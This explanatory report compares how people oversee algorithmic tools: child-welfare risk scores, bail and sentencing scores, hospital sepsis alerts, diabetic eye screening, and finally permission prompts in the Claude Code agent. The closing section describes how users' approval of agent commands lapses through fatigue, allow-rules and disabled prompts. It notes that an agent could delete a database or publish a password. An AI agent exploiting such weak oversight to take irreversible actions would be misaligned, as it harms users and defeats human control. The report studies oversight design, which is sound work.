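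The evidence on race is more mixed. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another county, found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparity in investigations of children with low scores. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, because a low score may reassure a worker who would otherwise have been too suspicious of a Black family, while a high score may still exaggerate the risk in a family with a long public record.

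Disability is a second subject of dispute. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union that found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents and higher screen-in rates for Black families. *The Number That Knocks*, an investigation by an advocacy newsletter (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a new US$6 million federal programme to pilot predictive tools in state, territorial and tribal child-welfare agencies, with hotline intake among the suggested uses. Agencies that adopt such tools may have less experienced staff than Allegheny had in 2016, and those staff may have fewer records to check a score against.

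## Risk scores in American courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail until the case ends. In many courts the judge first receives a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest if released. Some states also use risk scores at sentencing. Judges often depart from these scores, as Allegheny County's supervisors do from theirs. But researchers who measured each judge's results in one large city found that most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

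### How a score reaches a judge

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a risk-scoring tool used in an unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for new arrest and releasing everyone else, in most cases with regular check-ins.

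The judge sees the scores in a report that also contains details the formula ignores, such as the defendant's address and a description of the charge. A pretrial officer at the agency that prepares the report can recommend departing from the formula if a supervisor agrees. This happens in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions and also found that officers could override the tool. An officer may therefore have changed the advice before the judge receives it.

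The judge may reject the recommendation for any reason, but usually decides from the report alone, before the hearing. The hearing takes place by video, generally lasts less than five minutes, and rarely includes a question to the defendant.

In Kentucky, a 2011 law known as HB 463 made release without cash bail (money a defendant must put up to leave jail) the default for anyone with a low or moderate risk score. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* Polish advisers also had to give reasons, and feared that someone would read them. In Kentucky, nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and there was no penalty for ignoring them, The Intercept (2020) reported.

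Legislators mainly hoped to detain fewer people without causing more crime, and later simulations suggested that this was possible. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2017 study in which a model trained on bail data could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures assume that the model's ranking decides who is released, so they don't account for judges who disagree with it.

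Green describes rulings in Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 that allowed risk scores at sentencing on the grounds that judges kept discretion over how to use them. That discretion also let judges disagree with the scores, which could prevent the gains that legislators wanted.

### Kentucky's default

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the 2011 law. Judges' bail decisions changed considerably, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little, presumably because many of those now excused from cash bail would have paid it. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared.

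A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of the new default from the effects of other changes in 2011. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a way to isolate it. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky judges already knew defendants' risk levels before the law took effect, and the law added a recommendation of lenient bail for low and moderate scores.

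Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. Defendants close to the line pose almost the same risk, but only those below it received the new recommendation. For these marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Judges had learned nothing new about risk, so Albright suggests that following the recommendation gave them some protection from blame if a defendant they released went on to commit a crime.

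Black defendants benefited less. Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges seemed to treat "moderate risk" as low risk for a white defendant and as a warning for a Black one. Court records don't show what judges were thinking, but Albright's finding is consistent with Stevenson's description.

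The effect of this on racial disparity across the state is less clear. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises the Kentucky evidence as showing a wider gap in releases. Stevenson found no effect on the gap in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions. If judges in mostly white areas adopted the default more readily, the statewide gap could widen even if no judge treated similar defendants differently. Albright studied bail decisions and Stevenson studied detention, so both findings may be correct.

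### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to send fewer people convicted of nonviolent crimes to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration from the change. A 2019 version of the study reported that the scores did influence judges, who gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, although they seemed to use the scores less over time.

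Judges depart from the tool's recommendations partly because of defendants' age. A 19-year-old convicted of theft is statistically more likely to offend again than a 45-year-old with the same record, so the formula gives him more points. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that following the tool strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges' departures prevented some of this harm but also reduced the tool's benefits. Judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score.

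It is hard to say whether a lenient sentence for the 19-year-old is a mistake, even if he steals again. A sentence may serve several purposes, including fair punishment, and the score measures only one of the things a judge may consider. Bail decisions are easier to assess. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges are required by law to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so researchers can compare a judge and an algorithm on a single aim.

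### The selective-labels problem

Even with a single aim, half of the possible results are missing, because researchers can find out whether a defendant missed court or was arrested again only if the judge released that person. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes researchers can observe. The table applies the city's approximate rates to 1,000 defendants.

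| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Defendants | Would they have committed misconduct if released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 740 | Known |
| Release | Detain (an override) | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release (an override) | 85 | Known |
| Detain | Detain | 75 | Unknown |

Court records can't tell us which of the 100 detained people in the second row would have committed misconduct if released. Comparing them with released defendants who had the same scores may mislead, because the judge may have detained them for something else in the report, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues calculated that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and that range is too wide to be useful.

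Researchers used the court's rota to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Defendants arrested at the same time and place come before whichever judge is on shift, so over many cases the judges see similar mixes of people. Suppose three judges each handle 1,000 defendants for whom the tool recommends release. The first releases 800, the second 900 and the third all of them. The third judge's results cover all 1,000 defendants, and because her cases were assigned by chance, they show roughly how the other judges' defendants would have behaved if all of them had been released.

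When no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to 100% release. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for people the tool would release and 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this at other cut-offs to see how the tool would have performed if it had been stricter or more lenient.

They could then compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

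*Effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share, lowest scores first*

A positive result means the judge did worse than the tool. Holding the release rate constant separates skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends, but in the same order of risk, scores zero.

The Kentucky and Virginia studies mostly avoid the problem by measuring different things. Albright measured how a recommendation changed decisions, which doesn't require knowing whether any particular decision was right. Stevenson and Doleac looked for a change in overall public safety. These approaches can show that a policy fell short of its aims, but not which overrides were mistakes.

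### Which judges improved on the algorithm

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

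The researchers also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly all judges. The 90% figure is firmer, and changed little when the researchers relied less on extrapolation or gave more weight to serious crimes. A remaining weakness is that they counted any new arrest as misconduct, whether or not the person was guilty, so a judge who discounts arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods might look less skilled than she is.

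Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck doesn't explain the differences between them. A court that monitored only override rates could not have identified the stronger judges, because stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar records.

Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. Weaker judges were harder on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither is a good indicator of risk. They were more lenient than stronger judges when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though such factors do predict misconduct. In a survey about setting cash bail, weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while stronger judges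 gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money.

The two groups also set different conditions for release. At the same risk score, weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

Recent events also affected the groups differently. After weaker judges handled the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates barely changed. Such a case gives almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person.

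Misconduct rates under the weaker judges were 3.5 points higher than under the original tool, mostly because of this kind of inconsistency. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information in the reports, in effect copying the judges' usual habits. Those habits explained only about one point of the difference, so the weaker judges would have done better by following their own typical pattern every time.

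Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to how well judges did. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger ones, but the researchers tested eight characteristics on only 62 judges, so this could be a coincidence.

### Who holds the power, and what a mistake costs

Bail judges and Allegheny's supervisors both had information their tools lacked, and both could reject the tools' output. Their results may differ partly because Allegheny's staff were making up for a software fault, while the judges were mostly overriding a formula that worked reasonably well. Extra information is less useful in that case, and only the judges who could tell which details mattered gained from it.

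Judges also face different consequences for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly detaining them. If a defendant commits a violent crime after release, news reports may name the judge. When a judge jails someone who would have come back to court without trouble, nothing happens that could reveal the error. The selective-labels problem therefore affects judges as well as researchers, since judges can learn from bad releases but almost never from unnecessary detentions. *Roadblock to Reform*, the American Constitution Society's summary of research on Kentucky and Virginia, attributes part of the tools' failure to political pressure over how judges get and keep their jobs.

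Fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, which is an odd choice for someone mainly concerned with avoiding blame. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, by contrast, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Judges may also be concerned about legitimacy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the standing of the officials who use them, which gives judges a reason to be wary of the scores.

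Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct on average but lose the benefit of the best 10% of judges using their discretion. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting cash bail, but they did not test such training. It would also be difficult to identify the stronger judges in advance, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

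### Newer evidence and the tools today

Angelova and colleagues have since published their study in the *Review of Economic Studies* and repeat the 90% result in the abstract. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that several recent studies found frequent overrides. It also cites an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, 70% of the time.

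Kentucky replaced its 2011 formula with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. The mid-Atlantic city stopped using its tool in early 2020, at least temporarily, because the pandemic had ended the in-person interviews it relied on. The most detailed evidence on judges' overrides therefore concerns one city and a pre-pandemic version of its tool. Other courts could repeat the analysis for bail if they assign judges by rota and record each recommendation. Sentencing would remain difficult to analyse because judges may legitimately pursue aims that the score doesn't measure.

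## Diagnostic and warning tools in hospitals and clinics

Hospital staff can check a computer's output more easily than judges can, because they can examine the patient or order a blood test. A judge who jails a defendant almost never learns whether that person would have come back to court. But checking takes hospital staff time, and many of the warnings they receive are false.

Three American systems warn staff about sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis can look like many other illnesses. All three systems search patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis, but differ in who has to respond.

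| System | Who gets the warning first | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | A doctor or nurse, depending on the hospital | Reassess the patient or dismiss the alert |
| Sepsis Watch | A specialist nurse away from the bedside | Review the record and call the patient's doctor |
| TREWS | The clinician treating the patient | Confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it |

None of these systems can order treatment, so staff are in the loop. If they ignore a warning, the patient loses any benefit it offered but gets the same care she would have had without it. In the Polish system, by contrast, the formula's mistakes took effect when an adviser was inattentive. Clinicians do sometimes follow bad advice, and *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a study of mole-classifying software in which this happened. With sepsis alerts, however, the better-documented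 problem is that staff stop responding.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Human intervention occurs when a doctor or nurse sees the alert and decides whether to reassess the patient. This design depends on alerts arriving before staff have spotted the problem themselves, and on enough alerts being right to be worth the interruption.

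Neither assumption held up well at the University of Michigan's hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it about 63% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

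With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 (7%) whom staff had not promptly given antibiotics.

Epic disputed the conclusions, saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold that would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A lower threshold produces more false alarms in any such model, but this one was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths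 among sepsis patients.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Timing matters because the first model used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists that choice among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so if her order raises the score, the resulting alert may count as a correct prediction without giving her any new information.

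The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that Epic's sepsis model had a success rate of 87%, which fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

### How many alerts for one true case

In an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib (2021) gives the model's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert) as 33% and its specificity (the share of patients without sepsis who don't) as 83%. This means that 17% of patients without sepsis trigger a false alarm.

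Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and 7% of them, or 70 people, develop sepsis. The model flags 33% of the 70, which is about 23 true alerts. It also flags 17% of the other 930, which is about 158 false alerts. Staff therefore have 181 alerts to clear:

*Alerts per true case = (23 true alerts + 158 false alerts) ÷ 23 true alerts ≈ 8*

If a nurse needs five minutes for each alert, she spends about 15 hours on all of them, or 39 minutes for every true case. The other 47 patients with sepsis never trigger an alert, so staff have to notice that they are ill without the tool's help, perhaps while a colleague is busy checking false alarms.

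The burden also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients the hospital monitors. If only 2% develop it and the model is equally accurate, there are about 7 true alerts and 167 false ones, or 26 alerts per true case. If a hospital tries the model on very sick patients and then switches it on everywhere, its staff's work could therefore change considerably even though the software stays the same.

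These figures count each patient once, although the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and may flag the same person repeatedly. They also count an alert as correct if it comes days before the sepsis. The workload looks much heavier under a stricter test. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who reassessed patients each time the score exceeded 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

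A nurse who finds that seven in eight alerts are false has good reason to give the next one less attention, even though it might be correct. The commentary on Epic's model reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. It attributes this partly to alert fatigue and workload and partly to the model itself. Some staff may have checked on the patient without clicking on the alert, so the share of alerts they considered may be higher.

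Alert burden can also rise suddenly. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in Epic's sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. An alert threshold that was manageable in January might have produced more alerts than staff could handle by April.

### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it work

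Overloaded staff at Duke University's hospital had learned to dismiss the pop-up sepsis alerts from an earlier system. In 2016 a team there began work on a replacement, Sepsis Watch. It uses deep learning, in which a model learns complex patterns from large amounts of data. More unusually, the team chose to send the warnings to someone other than the treating doctor. Duke was both provider and deployer, so it could design the software together with the job built around it.

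According to Duke Health, the system collects vital signs, test results, medical history and other information from patients' records every five minutes, and analyses 86 variables. If a patient meets its criteria, it alerts the hospital's rapid-response team, whose nurses specialise in patients who are getting worse. A nurse then confers with the doctor in charge of the patient in the emergency department. They can dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment.

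People can intervene at two points on this route. The nurse decides how to interpret the alert and how to raise it, and the doctor then decides on treatment. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers present the project as support for clinical decisions, and the doctor at the bedside keeps the final say. The nurse's formal role is mainly to pass on information.

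In practice, the nurses did much more. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of the system's introduction, found that it disrupted working relationships, which the nurses then had to mend. A nurse might have to tell a doctor that a computer predicted sepsis, even though the doctor usually outranked her and had already seen the patient. If she called at a bad moment or seemed to question the doctor's competence, the doctor might be less willing to listen the next time.

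The nurses learned how to handle these conversations. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, an account of a discussion with Duke staff, describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins observed them dealing with professional hierarchies and managing their own and the doctors' emotions as they decided how to communicate a risk score. The researchers call this "repair work" and argue that it is often hidden and undervalued. A description of the software would leave this work out, so a hospital that bought Sepsis Watch without providing for such nurses might get the same scores but very different results.

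The arrangement moves much of the work of handling alerts from emergency doctors to nurses, who have time set aside for it and can filter out some warnings. The warnings that still reach doctors are probably more credible as a result, but the system depends on a small group of nurses. If the hospital gave them other duties, doctors would be less protected from false alarms.

Elish described the tool's development in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) and co-wrote the developers' 2019 paper, so she isn't a wholly outside observer. Her access to the project helps explain how she could document work that nobody had planned. Her study is good evidence of what kept the system running, but a study of that kind can't establish how many patients the system helped.

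### TREWS and the value of a prompt response

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) for sepsis. After an alert, the treating clinicians open a page in the patient's record and confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they know more. The page lists the measurements behind the alert and marks the most important ones with a star.

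Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that the system generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Most comparable systems get responses to between 6% and 45% of alerts or, like Duke's, need dedicated staff.

Part of the explanation is that clinicians found more of the alerts to be right, confirming sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. This figure can't be compared directly with Epic's, because the clinicians had already seen the alert and it may have influenced them. Still, alerts that staff confirm this often are much harder to dismiss than alerts that are nearly always false.

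After feedback from clinicians, the developers had also changed the timing of the alerts. The version Henry and colleagues studied held back each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, because a doctor who sees a warning before any symptoms has nothing to check it against. The delay gave up some early warning, the usual selling point of such systems, so that clinicians could verify the alert, much as Allegheny's screeners could check a score against the original family records.

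Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals. Most could not explain how the model worked, and some wrongly believed it only checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits, like the alert it replaced. They still used it, judging it by experience, by what colleagues said and by studies of its accuracy. They had little time to look at the starred measurements. They also relied on what they could see at the bedside. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency doctor said. Many valued being able to question the developers and ask for changes.

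Staff used the alerts for more than diagnosis. Emergency nurses, for example, used them to decide which patients a doctor should see first. But some clinicians feared that colleagues would stop making their own assessments. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to enforce standard treatment even when a doctor disagreed, which would make it risky to dismiss an alert although the system would still allow it.

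A high response rate shows that clinicians engaged with the system, but not that patients benefited. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) examined 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or nearly a fifth lower in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

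It is uncertain whether TREWS saved those lives, although the commentary that criticises Epic's model credits it with reducing deaths. Nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. A doctor might confirm an obvious case at once but hesitate over someone with cancer and heart failure, whose symptoms have several possible causes and who is more likely to die anyway. Fast responses may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other ways. Adjusting for recorded severity removes only some of these differences.

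Both groups of patients in the comparison also had alerts. Even if a fast response did reduce deaths, the comparison wouldn't show how many patients would have died without TREWS, since doctors might have recognised some cases just as quickly by themselves. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians received no alerts.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Clinics in Thailand had difficulty getting any result from a deep learning system that Google developed to assess photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so nurses take these photographs to find damage early. Normally the nurse made a first assessment and sent the photographs to an eye specialist, but Google's system was designed to assess them in the clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*,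 Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that used the system.

The system was designed for clear, well-lit photographs and rejected any that fell short, which was sensible because a blurred photograph can hide disease. But many clinics took the photographs in ordinary rooms that staff couldn't fully darken. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that the system, which Google had described as 90% accurate, rejected more than 20% of images because of problems such as variable lighting.

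The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of photographs rejected. If a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and the system rejects 20% of the photographs, between 20% and 40% of patients have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs are rejected.

The nurse could intervene mainly before the assessment, by retaking a poor photograph, and had little say afterwards. Beede and colleagues found that nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they felt able to read themselves. Retakes took time in busy clinics, and slow internet connections added delays. Patients whose images the system couldn't assess, some of whom had healthy eyes, had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

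Rejecting an image is a form of deferral, in which the system passes the case to a person under a stated rule. The rule made sense as a way to keep each assessment accurate, but its designers apparently hadn't allowed for the number of cases it would refer or the burden a referral placed on the patient. Letting nurses overrule rejections would have avoided some unnecessary journeys, but nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, and some might have cleared a patient who needed treatment.

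Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* presents the fieldwork as part of the long process of turning research into a useful product. A later study in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the system about as accurate as retina specialists. Its positive results were right 79% of the time, compared with 76% for the specialists. The study, which Google partly funded, also warns that large screening programmes need to account for local conditions and workflows. A system can be accurate on the images it accepts and still be hard to use in a clinic that can't produce enough acceptable images, so the accuracy results are consistent with the earlier fieldwork.

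### Revised models and newer hospital evidence

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested it at four American health systems, using 227,091 hospital visits from after each had started using it. The researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, so the comparison is fair:

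| Range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Flagged patients per true case | 7–14 | 4–8 |

The new version is clearly better, and it still performed reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But when every score above the threshold is counted, staff would still have to deal with or silence about 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The researchers suggest adding a step to separate true alerts from false ones, such as a team discussion or a check by the bedside nurse, which is similar to what Duke built.

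A hospital also can't simply copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the model couldn't have warned anyone in time.

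Sepsis records depend partly on what staff did, much as bail records cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would not appear as a missed case. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, which could make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes it less likely that alerts added many cases in this way.

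Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second. A 2025 study tested the Sepsis Watch model at several other sites.

Better predictions may not help patients, and the 2026 study wasn't designed to measure deaths. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, found comparatively few prospective studies of clinical AI in real working conditions. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis warning systems for emergency care, measured what happened to patients or their treatment.

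One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, which avoids the main weakness of the TREWS study. When clinicians received alerts, 68% of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is fairly good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but the evidence that they improve survival is weaker. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), concluded that recent studies don't support claims that sepsis prediction tools reduce deaths among adults compared with usual care.

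## Permission prompts in coding agents

A programmer often can't ignore a coding agent's permission prompt the way a nurse can leave a sepsis alert unanswered and carry on working. The agent waits for an answer, and the quickest answer is to approve the request.

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug on a website's payment page. The agent reads the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands on the programmer's computer, for example to install a component or test the result. With the same access, it could delete a database or publish a password.

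### A prompt for every command

Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes the original default, in which the agent asked for approval before every file write and every bash command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This kept users in the loop, but they couldn't start a long task and walk away.

The user had more real authority than most of the people in the other deployments. She could refuse any command and, unlike a Polish adviser, didn't have to justify the refusal. But the design relied on the doubtful assumption that she would read each command, work out what it would do and compare that with what she had asked for, dozens or even hundreds of times a day.

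According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. The same study analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. These add up to more than 105, so a few reports must involve both problems.

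### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Like the low override rate in Poland, these figures don't show how many errors got through. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it still suspects that many users click without reading. Part of its reason is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands.

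The 39% figure shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they would catch a harmful command if the prompt were clearer. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it comes before the work rather than in the middle of it, and the user knows what she wants the agent to build. She may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, without considering safety.

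Many users had also created allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain kinds of commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for bash commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent had allowed every command outright, and another 43% had allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them over the internet, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent.

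A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. The 97% figure covers only prompts that appeared, so it leaves out the sessions with the least human review.

An allow-rule also applies one decision to many commands, so a user who creates a rule on a busy afternoon may be approving commands the agent won't propose until the following week. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that permission systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

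### Lapsed attention or a different way of supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents and models, supports a more favourable reading. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

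Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which would mean moving from in the loop to on the loop.

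Other research confirms that programmers do more to supervise agents than answer prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

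Experienced users' reasons for interrupting suggest that they were watching whether the work was going well, but not necessarily checking whether each command was safe. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted into categories, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous command wasn't a separate category among the common reasons.

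Interruptions may also have risen for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The original default pushed newcomers towards approving individual actions, and users who can refuse the next command have less need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, and some may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

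Watching works best when harm develops slowly or someone can undo it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can react. The study classified only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API as irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

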